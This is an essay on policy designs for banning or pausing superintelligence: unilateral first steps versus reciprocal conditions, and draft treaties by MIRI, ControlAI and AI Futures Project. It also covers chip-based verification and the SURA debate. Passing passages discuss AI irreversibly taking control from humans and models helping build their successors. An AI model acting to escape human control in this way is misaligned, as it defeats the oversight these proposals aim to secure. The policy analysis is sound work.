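# Unilateral First Steps and Reciprocal Conditions in Proposals to Ban Superintelligence

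## What stopping first and stopping together mean

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, uses a broader definition that includes any system that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The difference matters to legislators because a law using the broader definition would apply to earlier and weaker systems. Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

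People who want the law to stop the development of superintelligence mainly fear that developers would lose control of it, which could lead to human extinction. Some propose a ban, a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts until stated conditions hold, such as scientific consensus on safety. Others propose a pause, a halt to training the most capable ("frontier") models that ends on a planned date or once some condition holds. The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people signed it.

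The leading developers are American, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Under either measure, a halt could begin in the United States, in China or in both at once. Much of the opposition to a ban is to one of these sequences rather than to a ban itself.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it the same day. The signatories included the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute announced almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter, and its list of open letters later showed 134,015.

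The Statement is one sentence long, and Hardin (2026) quotes it in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's account of the launch. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. These conditions cover only how the ban ends. The sentence does not specify how the ban should begin, and it names no country. A senator could therefore draft an American law to take effect next month, or instruct diplomats to negotiate with China and do nothing at home until they succeeded, and either approach would be consistent with the wording.

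The signatories read the statement differently. One of them, a scientist writing in Asia Times, took it as a call for a "global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That sounds more like a licensing rule, which a single country could adopt alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, saw its value in creating common knowledge that building superintelligence under present conditions is unacceptable, which need not involve a particular policy in the short term. The statement doesn't specify the order of events, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign but left the hardest part of the design to others.

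### The objection about China

The aim is popular. In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Critics, as Roussel and colleagues observe, mostly attack the feasibility of a ban, with China in mind. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that the country "cannot have a moratorium" because it would lose its edge to China, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

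The serious argument behind that remark begins with military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which sets out the argument in order to attack it, finds that it depends on superintelligence giving a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it. This would require a sudden increase in military capability, since rivals can keep up with a gradual one, and the new system would have to undermine even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, expects an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If he is right, the country that arrives second will have no later chance to correct its mistake.

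Suppose next that Chinese developers carry on. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this point against the Statement by citing Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. An American halt would then fail even as a safety measure, because an uncontrolled superintelligence endangers people everywhere, whoever built it. Americans would give up the benefits of building one, still live with the risk, and depend on the care of a government they do not trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives this as a reason for building the technology at all, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that abstaining may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in developing AI and should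 not squander their advantage.

A country's lead is the time by which its best models are ahead of another country's. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. On this view, a country that stops first weakens its bargaining position, because it gives up the lead that might have persuaded its rival to stop.

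Critics dispute each step. Katzke and Futerman respond to the first by arguing that a technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Even if every step is right, the argument counts against a Western halt that goes on while China continues, but not against a halt that both sides enter together. It also has much less force against a Western halt that is short compared with the lead. Designers of bans have used both kinds of halt in their proposals.

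### Four designs

An unconditional stop is a one-sided halt that continues whatever the rival does. Such a clause might read: "From January 1, no person under United States jurisdiction may develop superintelligence." Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari came close to this when she urged Congress, in a post that Common Dreams reported, to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", with no condition about China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he adds that if his company ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". That promise has a condition about safety but none about rivals, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about authoritarian states.

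The second design also begins with one side alone, but it has a continuation condition, which must be met for the restraint to continue. For example, a clause could read, "The halt begins on January 1 and lapses on July 1 unless the President certifies that China has begun an equivalent halt." The country takes a unilateral first step, an act of restraint before the rival has agreed to anything, and then waits to see whether the rival reciprocates. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed a strategy of small, announced steps of this kind, called GRIT.

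A public offer with a start condition, which must hold before a country begins to restrain itself, reverses the order. For example, the United States could publicly offer to halt development within thirty days of China beginning a halt that American inspectors can confirm. Until then, American companies would continue as before. Mark Beall, who later signed the Statement, suggested something like this to Congress. He wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, and thought that "maybe there could be a deal" if the two countries could put appropriate verification in place (Beall, 2025). This offer is tentative, since he does not promise that a deal would follow.

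The fourth design is a treaty that binds nobody until named states ratify it: "This treaty enters into force when the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom have all ratified it." Lawyers call such a requirement an entry-into-force threshold. As with the public offer, nobody has to move first, but more governments have a veto. If each of the five had a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the treaty would have only a 59 percent chance of taking effect. Governments influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but each state added to the list is one more that can block the treaty.

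Many published plans are hard to place among these four. Axios' *First look* (2026) described one in which all major world powers would make a deal and the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". This is a plan for slowing down together, but such an agreement could start with either a treaty or matched national laws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI, two organisations that want to prevent superintelligence, have drafted more detailed proposals.

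### Conditions on starting and conditions on continuing

A proposal can be both unilateral and conditional, though debates about a ban usually treat the two as opposites. In one of the example clauses, the United States begins a halt alone, but the halt lapses after six months unless China cooperates. The word "conditional" therefore doesn't specify whether the condition applies to starting restraint or continuing it. The table shows what happens under each of the four example clauses if China does not cooperate.

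| Design | If China never stops | If China stops, then resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional stop | The American halt goes on | The American halt goes on |
| First step with a continuation condition | The American halt begins, then lapses after six months | The halt goes on, unless the clause provides for later checks |
| Public offer with a start condition | The American halt never begins | The halt goes on, unless the offer also has a continuation condition |
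| Treaty with an entry-into-force threshold | Nobody is bound | The treaty's rules on breach and withdrawal decide |

As the right-hand column shows, a start condition protects a country only once. After China has met it, the United States is as exposed to China later changing its mind as it would be under any other halt, so a careful drafter would want both kinds of condition.

The two kinds also differ in what the rival can learn from them. An offer requires no sacrifice until the other side accepts it, so officials in Beijing can learn little from it about American intentions. They might reasonably suspect that the United States made the offer because it expected a refusal. A halt that has already begun is better evidence because it involves a sacrifice from the start. But a government that doubts its rival will resume work has good reason to let the deadline approach and gain ground in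 the meantime. ChinaTalk estimates the American lead at six or seven months, so a six-month halt would use up nearly all of it if Chinese developers kept their present speed.

A condition for continuing restraint can depend on something other than the rival's response. Amodei wants to "pace" training rather than halt it, so that safety work can keep up, and he would have the democracies begin this among themselves. But he would limit the slowdown to the size of the American lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the passage and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes from current policy that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". This is a problem for any design that depends on the lead. If officials never name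 a number, they can always judge the present lead too small and never begin the restraint that was supposed to start without China.

### Verification

Any condition about a rival requires verification, a way to confirm that the rival has in fact stopped, for instance by inspecting data centres or tracking the specialised chips used to train large models. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and that verification has historically worked under these conditions. Their first claim looks weaker than it did in 2024. Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI systems across the industry were beginning to help build their own successors, so the dangerous work may be going on inside the same companies that sell chatbots and coding tools,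 and on the same machines. A country that stops first and hopes its rival will follow also has to convince that rival that the halt is genuine. Anthropic has committed itself, without waiting for other companies, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei calls this the key step for making commitments verifiable. It is unclear whether Chinese officials would believe evaluators working inside an American company.

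Attempts to stop can fail in two ways. The first mover can be exploited if it stops while its rival continues and takes the lead, an outcome game theorists call the sucker's payoff. Alternatively, both governments can end up waiting. Each would rather stop together than race, but each has announced that it will stop when the other does, so both continue. A country that makes its rival's restraint a condition for stopping, rather than for staying stopped, protects itself against exploitation but makes this waiting more likely. A first mover with a six-month deadline and working verification can at least say in advance how long it will be exposed, while two governments waiting for each other have no deadline, and their companies go on building.

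## What current proposals ask of each country

Most detailed plans for stopping or slowing the development of superintelligence would bind the United States and China at the same time, so neither would have to go first. They rely on inspections and control of the chip supply to make both countries comply. Two proposals, however, would let one country act first. ControlAI would welcome a ban on superintelligence from any single country, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, suggested in August 2026 that the United States slow its own companies before China agrees to anything.

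### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each member would promise not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances toward it. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test a system for that ability, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

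The main limits apply to training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, so the treaty would forbid new models on the scale of some released by 2025. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

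To check compliance, members would find the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at their rated speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, and real training runs reach perhaps half that speed. Someone who stayed just under the chip limit could break the training ban only very slowly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives each country 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate the clusters above the chip limit and gather them into declared sites.

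Counting chips would not be enough for long. On past trends, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same margin of safety, members would have to cut the unmonitored limit from sixteen chips to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, and verify compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions are still probably the weakest part of the plan, because a government can hide a few dozen researchers far more easily than a data centre.

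The two versions of the treaty differ on who governs it. Scher and colleagues begin with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, which can make new decisions only by consensus. The council must approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another country finds suspicious, so either member could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. The other would then have to rely on satellites and its intelligence agencies. The council in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve an inspection. A country that had stopped and wanted proof that its rival had stopped too would be safer with the larger council, but neither government seems likely to give up its veto.

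MIRI's researchers reject a halt by the leading country alone. They estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think the next closest developer would also undo a joint halt by the United States and China, in perhaps a couple of years, unless it were enforced worldwide. They therefore propose harsh terms for countries that don't join. Only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would deny chips and manufacturing equipment to everyone else, and could add sanctions. If a state still seemed to be working toward superintelligence, they could escalate to other means of disrupting the project.

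This pressure would come from a coalition that already included China. Scher and colleagues plausibly expect that the United States and China together could bring in or suppress any other developer, but they offer no comparable reason to think that the United States and its allies could do the same to China. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore propose building up in stages, starting with international transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding duties as political will grows. The text on the book's website, by contrast, advises against smaller first steps that leave AI research running. Under either proposal, the halt would have no fixed end and might last for decades.

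### ControlAI's separate rules for superintelligence and its ingredients

ControlAI treats superintelligence differently from the ingredients for making it, which Leahy and Alfour call "precursors" in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the organisation. Precursors include computing power and the AI systems now in use. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, which they describe as a step of "unilateral disarmament". Armies, laboratories and businesses all depend on precursors, so a country that gave them up alone would lose military and economic power and could only hope that its rivals followed.

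Leahy and Alfour also think such a ban would fail to achieve its aim, because AI companies could build abroad or use their existing data centres more efficiently. They cite the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that training GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, may have cost around $43,000, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Their alternative is a set of international agreements "whose provisions only kick-in once a critical mass of actors have joined". This is an entry-into-force threshold, but they don't say how many states must join or which ones. They presumably mean to include China, since otherwise the United States could be bound while China carries on, which is the "leap of faith" they reject. Requiring China to join would give it a veto over whether the agreements take effect.

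ControlAI opposes one-sided restrictions on the precursors to superintelligence, but says it is good for countries to ban superintelligence itself unilaterally. The two positions are consistent if superintelligence is as uncontrollable as ControlAI believes, because a country then gives up nothing of value by renouncing it. The law would be difficult to draft, however. Legislators would have to decide when a training run is heading toward superintelligence, and a cautious test would also cover large runs that produce useful military and commercial systems. MIRI's limit, which is below the scale of some released models, shows how far a cautious drafter might go. A unilateral ban with a high limit would require a country to give up little but might come too late, while a low limit would make the ban the kind of precursor restriction that ControlAI opposes.

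Leahy and Alfour want mutual monitoring and escalating penalties, such as export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size and trade embargoes on those that automate too much of their economies. They say that countries have a right to defend themselves against any state that pursues superintelligence. They set no deadline for reaching an agreement.

### Stopping production of training chips

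In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "hardwired pause" in a Mint article. Chipmakers would stop producing chips capable of training frontier models. They would still make chips for inference (running a finished model), and could build an approved model directly into the circuits, making the chip impractical for training a new one. As these chips spread, owners would retire their older chips. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more. To cheat by training on a scale well beyond today's frontier, a country would have to divert hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years and persuade everyone else that it was using them for inference.

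This design is attractive because it would make a renewed race slow to start. Scher and colleagues considered a similar option and estimated that a country might need ten years or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. That would give other governments plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using current AI, and accepted that a country could then break out faster.

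But a hardware halt is hard to combine with a unilateral first step. A country that has only told its companies to stop training can let them start again if its rival doesn't follow within six months, but one that has scrapped its training chips and converted its factories can't. The Berkeley professors avoid this problem by assuming that the United States and China cooperate from the beginning. They argue that both would keep to the deal because they would be playing a repeated game, in which the future losses from a breakdown could outweigh the immediate gain from cheating. They don't say what should happen if one country never joins, and they give no date by which countries should begin. They warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips.

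Countries other than the United States and China have some control over whether such a pause could start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and that three firms produce the fast memory the chips need. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, argues in *Building the Pause Button* that part of the means to impose a pause already exists, because ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan, and the Dutch government already requires permits to export the machines.

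If the Netherlands stopped supplying and servicing these machines, it could slow both rivals at once without either having to go first. But it would not slow them equally. China has a chip designer, Huawei, and a chip manufacturer, SMIC. PauseAI also lists SMEE, a Chinese maker of lithography machines, alongside ASML, though only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines. Chinese officials would probably not see a stoppage arranged among American allies as neutral.

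### Plan A and the case for regulating at home first

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year scenario. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is a slowdown rather than a ban, since companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the two governments pause development at systems about as able as the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

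Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. An American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two countries therefore need to finish their safety work before a hidden project could succeed. Other states join later, in exchange for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

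If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than when they began, and could race faster. Plan A would have them destroy whatever they had added. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each might build its data centres in a country where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

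The planners think China would accept partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. For the same reason, a tie would be hard to sell in Washington, which seems to want the largest possible lead. The planners put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists failure of the initial treaty first among the ways the plan could go wrong. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan "contains only half of a deal", because it explains at length how the two governments would see and destroy each other's computing power but has no procedures for making decisions together.

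The team soon reconsidered the order of events. By late July Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with four ways to do this:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
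- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies publish;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research;
- a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that a company may run, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

The authors suggest starting with the simplest measures and moving toward the risk ceiling. They would use either the second or the third option, but not both. They believe the federal government could impose a slowdown immediately, with almost no preparation.

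China's response would affect how long the restraint lasted and how strict it was. The authors hope that the Chinese government would follow because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it didn't, and Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. American regulators could also make smaller adjustments, tightening the risk ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relaxing it if China accelerated. Chinese officials could then see that more restraint by China would lead to more by the United States.

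The paper estimates that this policy alone could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement might gain decades. Its illustrative calculation assumes a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans if development proceeds at full speed. Careful American regulation that still kept the country ahead of China would reduce this to about 40 percent. In this example, much of the danger remains when the United States is only as cautious as its lead allows.

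AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computer use but not to change anything. Inspectors with that access could probably check whether companies were obeying a ban on automated AI research, which satellite images and chip counts can't show. Auditors chosen by Washington might not convince Beijing that American companies had slowed down. But under this proposal, each country would have to let its main rival's officials read its most valuable commercial secrets.

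### If China never joins

The table sets these designs side by side. ControlAI appears twice because it has one rule for superintelligence and another for precursors.

| Proposal | Who stops first | What starts the obligation | How others check | If China never joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody | The treaty's entry into force | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence | The plan depends on China as a founding leader |
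| Leahy and Alfour, precursors | Nobody | A "critical mass" of members | Mutual monitoring | Unclear whether the agreement could start |
| Leahy and Alfour, superintelligence | Any willing country | That country's own law | Not specified | The national ban can stand |
| Hardwired pause, in Mint | Nobody | Agreement between states | Chip census, monitored factories | Not addressed |
| Plan A | Nobody | A deal between the United States and China | Audited data centres | The joint slowdown never begins |
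| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | The United States | American regulation | Auditors inside companies | The United States slows for a time, then can speed up |

Only the August plan describes what an American government would do if it slowed its own companies and China did not respond. Its condition for ending the slowdown is loose, because the plan sets no date by which China must respond and doesn't define when Chinese dominance would count as imminent. A nervous president could decide within weeks that it was imminent, and Chinese officials would not know what they had to do to keep the American slowdown going.

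A plan that begins only once China agrees must give the Chinese government a reason to agree. MIRI's researchers rely mainly on fear of extinction, and Plan A adds the appeal of a tie. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, would add a threat. It argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would forgo the throttling once China agrees to slow down.

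This would give the United States something to bargain with before it had restrained its own companies. The threat would work only if Chinese officials believed both that the Americans could carry it out and that they would drop it after a deal. The second would be harder to believe, because a government that wants the largest possible lead has every reason to keep holding back its rival.

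## The argument over stopping without a partner

Most campaigners for a pause want China to stop at the same time as the United States. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote parts of Plan A, complains that opponents argue as if the campaigners wanted America to stop alone. In his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, with each country monitoring the other's data centres. The opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally. The supporter asks whether the worry is that China would refuse, that it would sign and then cheat, or that the economy would suffer, but the opponent only repeats that a unilateral pause would hand the future to China.

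The complaint is accurate about the people Alexander quotes. PauseAI asks for a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he doesn't want any country to stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. But the supporter's claim that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" is a little too strong. Congresswoman Ansari's call for a pause had no condition about China, and ControlAI welcomes national bans on superintelligence.

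The supporter promises to criticise anyone who actually demands a unilateral pause. Alexander published such a criticism himself in the autumn of 2026, in a post called "Against SURA".

### Alexander's case

SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander attributes three demands to its advocates, which Mowshowitz quotes in his reply. Each concerns people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that it is vital to align AI with human values:

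- Companies that hold this view must stop, even if they expect their rivals to race on.
- Employees who hold it should quit, whatever their role and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that come to hold it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

Alexander supports a global pause, and calls any plan that aims at one "Plan A". He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of surviving therefore depends on a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes this fallback in four steps. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release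 it at the last moment before the others catch up. If the careful companies had stopped years earlier, they would have no lead to use.

Plan C therefore includes a pause that some developers begin while others carry on. Alexander and his critics disagree mostly about when to use the lead. He would save it until the most capable models are available to help with safety research, while the critics would use some of it now in the hope that others follow.

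In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, Alexander put the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and said that "a really good Plan C+" had a 90 percent or greater chance of working. He reached the second figure by cutting the 25 percent risk to a little less than half, because such a plan would be much better than what he actually expects. The 90 percent therefore applies to a fallback that companies carry out unusually well. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

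The greater the existing risk, the less a lone stop would have to achieve to be worthwhile. Suppose that a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would remove the danger, and that without one the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent. If the most careful company stopped and this raised the risk without a pause to 30 percent, the stop would also have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 25 percent to keep the overall risk the same. For someone who thinks the risk without a pause is 90 percent and would rise to 95, an increase from 10 to about 15 percent would be enough. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless can therefore reasonably support a lone stop that Alexander would reject, even if they agree with him about how rivals would respond.

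### The replies

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A is unlikely, which he considers Alexander's strongest point, and that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But he thinks a partial stop could help or hurt. If every careful researcher left a company, nobody there would be working seriously on alignment, but if just one left and explained why, the company would lose little and the public would learn something. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* lists "attention-getting resignations" among the events that made AI leaders confront the danger in 2026, which supports him on this point. Mowshowitz also denies that SURA has become the consensus among people worried about AI. He says few defend the full version, and even a weaker one has only minority support.

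Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of his opponents' position, much as Alexander had accused critics of a mutual pause of doing. In Irving's preferred version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments as well. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to adapt the definition as others join. It moves staff to alignment research and product work instead of laying them off. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training. This is a first step with a condition for continuing, which none of Alexander's three demands includes.

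Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He argues that in practice it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for American dominance in AI, since both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. He also uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. Alexander once argued for "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin groups racing with violence and rhetoric, because a Chinese laboratory that trusted its own values could adopt Plan C word for word. This is a good reason to expect Plan C to provoke rivals, but it doesn't show that stopping alone would turn out better.

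### Whether a stop destroys the fallback

A company that can end its pause may still have most of its lead when it resumes. The LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic stop for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders check. The post argues that Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could not catch up much in that time. A commenter replies that such a pause would be "a one-time-only irreversible move" with very little chance of spreading. Both could be right, because the company could restart its training runs but not recover the lost months, and a second announcement would probably attract less attention. The company might also return weaker. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every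 week.

Others disagree about whether a general halt could be undone. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks humanity is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, because people would not forget a technology that promised so much. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, which would be hard to rebuild after a pause. This argument concerns a pause across the whole industry, since investors can move their money to competitors when a single company pauses, and the momentum continues.

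Irving's version weakens the fallback least because the company keeps its staff. It can restart a training run much sooner than it could replace a team of experienced alignment researchers, so Alexander's objection applies most strongly to the demand that employees quit.

The fallback may also be less secure than Alexander assumes. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He also warns that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance the system would leak or be stolen. Plan C requires such a delay. A theft could end the lead just when the careful companies had begun to use it, while there would be less to steal from a company that paused earlier.

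It is also uncertain whether a careful developer's lead would go toward safety. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between the two kinds of research lost most of its meaning. This is a problem for Irving too, because staff who move from capabilities to alignment during a pause may go on making their company's models more capable.

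### Whether a promise to resume weakens the signal

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote about the option of a pause. Gary Marcus called its words a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, because he expected the company to rush ahead anyway. An actual halt is harder to dismiss, but a company that promises to resume gives up less, so a three-month pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than a permanent one.

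But a permanent stop gives rivals little reason to respond, because nothing they do will affect the careful company's decision. If it plans to resume, competitors who would like a slower race can keep it paused by pausing themselves, while those who want to win can wait. According to the LessWrong post, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said that they would stop if the others did, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies seem less likely to follow. The promise would probably help persuade Altman and Hassabis but have little effect on the rest.

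A pause may also influence governments. The post says that Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release alarmed officials around the world more than the model's hacking abilities did. Its example is Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, who called for a German AI safety institute, though the hacking abilities may have worried her just as much. A politician who takes a pause as a warning has no reason to ignore it just because the company plans to resume, and a resumption date might even make legislators act sooner.

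### Who judges whether a rival has followed

A company could instead pledge to stop only if all its competitors stop. Irving denies that this is easier to ask for than a unilateral pause, even though the company gives up nothing until its competitors stop. A company keeping such a pledge must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are stopping and what they will do next, and he says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A company pausing alone only has to give instructions to its own staff.

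Events in 2026 give him some support. In March, protesters asked the leading AI companies to promise a mutual pause. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 424* that this was a reasonable request but very unlikely to succeed. Hassabis had informally agreed in principle, and Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment. That summer OpenAI paused some of its training without any such agreement, although security incidents had given it its own reasons to pause.

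OpenAI's pause also showed how hard it can be to tell whether a rival has followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies were taking precautions, such as releasing models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped. People at the two companies could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had declined to follow or had already done as much. Irving's plan would make these disputes more common, because each company would begin with its own definition of a pause.

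His plan also requires a judgement about rivals, but only after the pause has begun. If the evidence is unclear, what happens next depends on how the promise is worded. A company that said it would resume on July 1 unless it was satisfied that others had stopped would resume. A company that said it would stay paused until an outside panel found that a rival was still training would stay paused. A company that had pledged to pause only once others had stopped would not pause at all.

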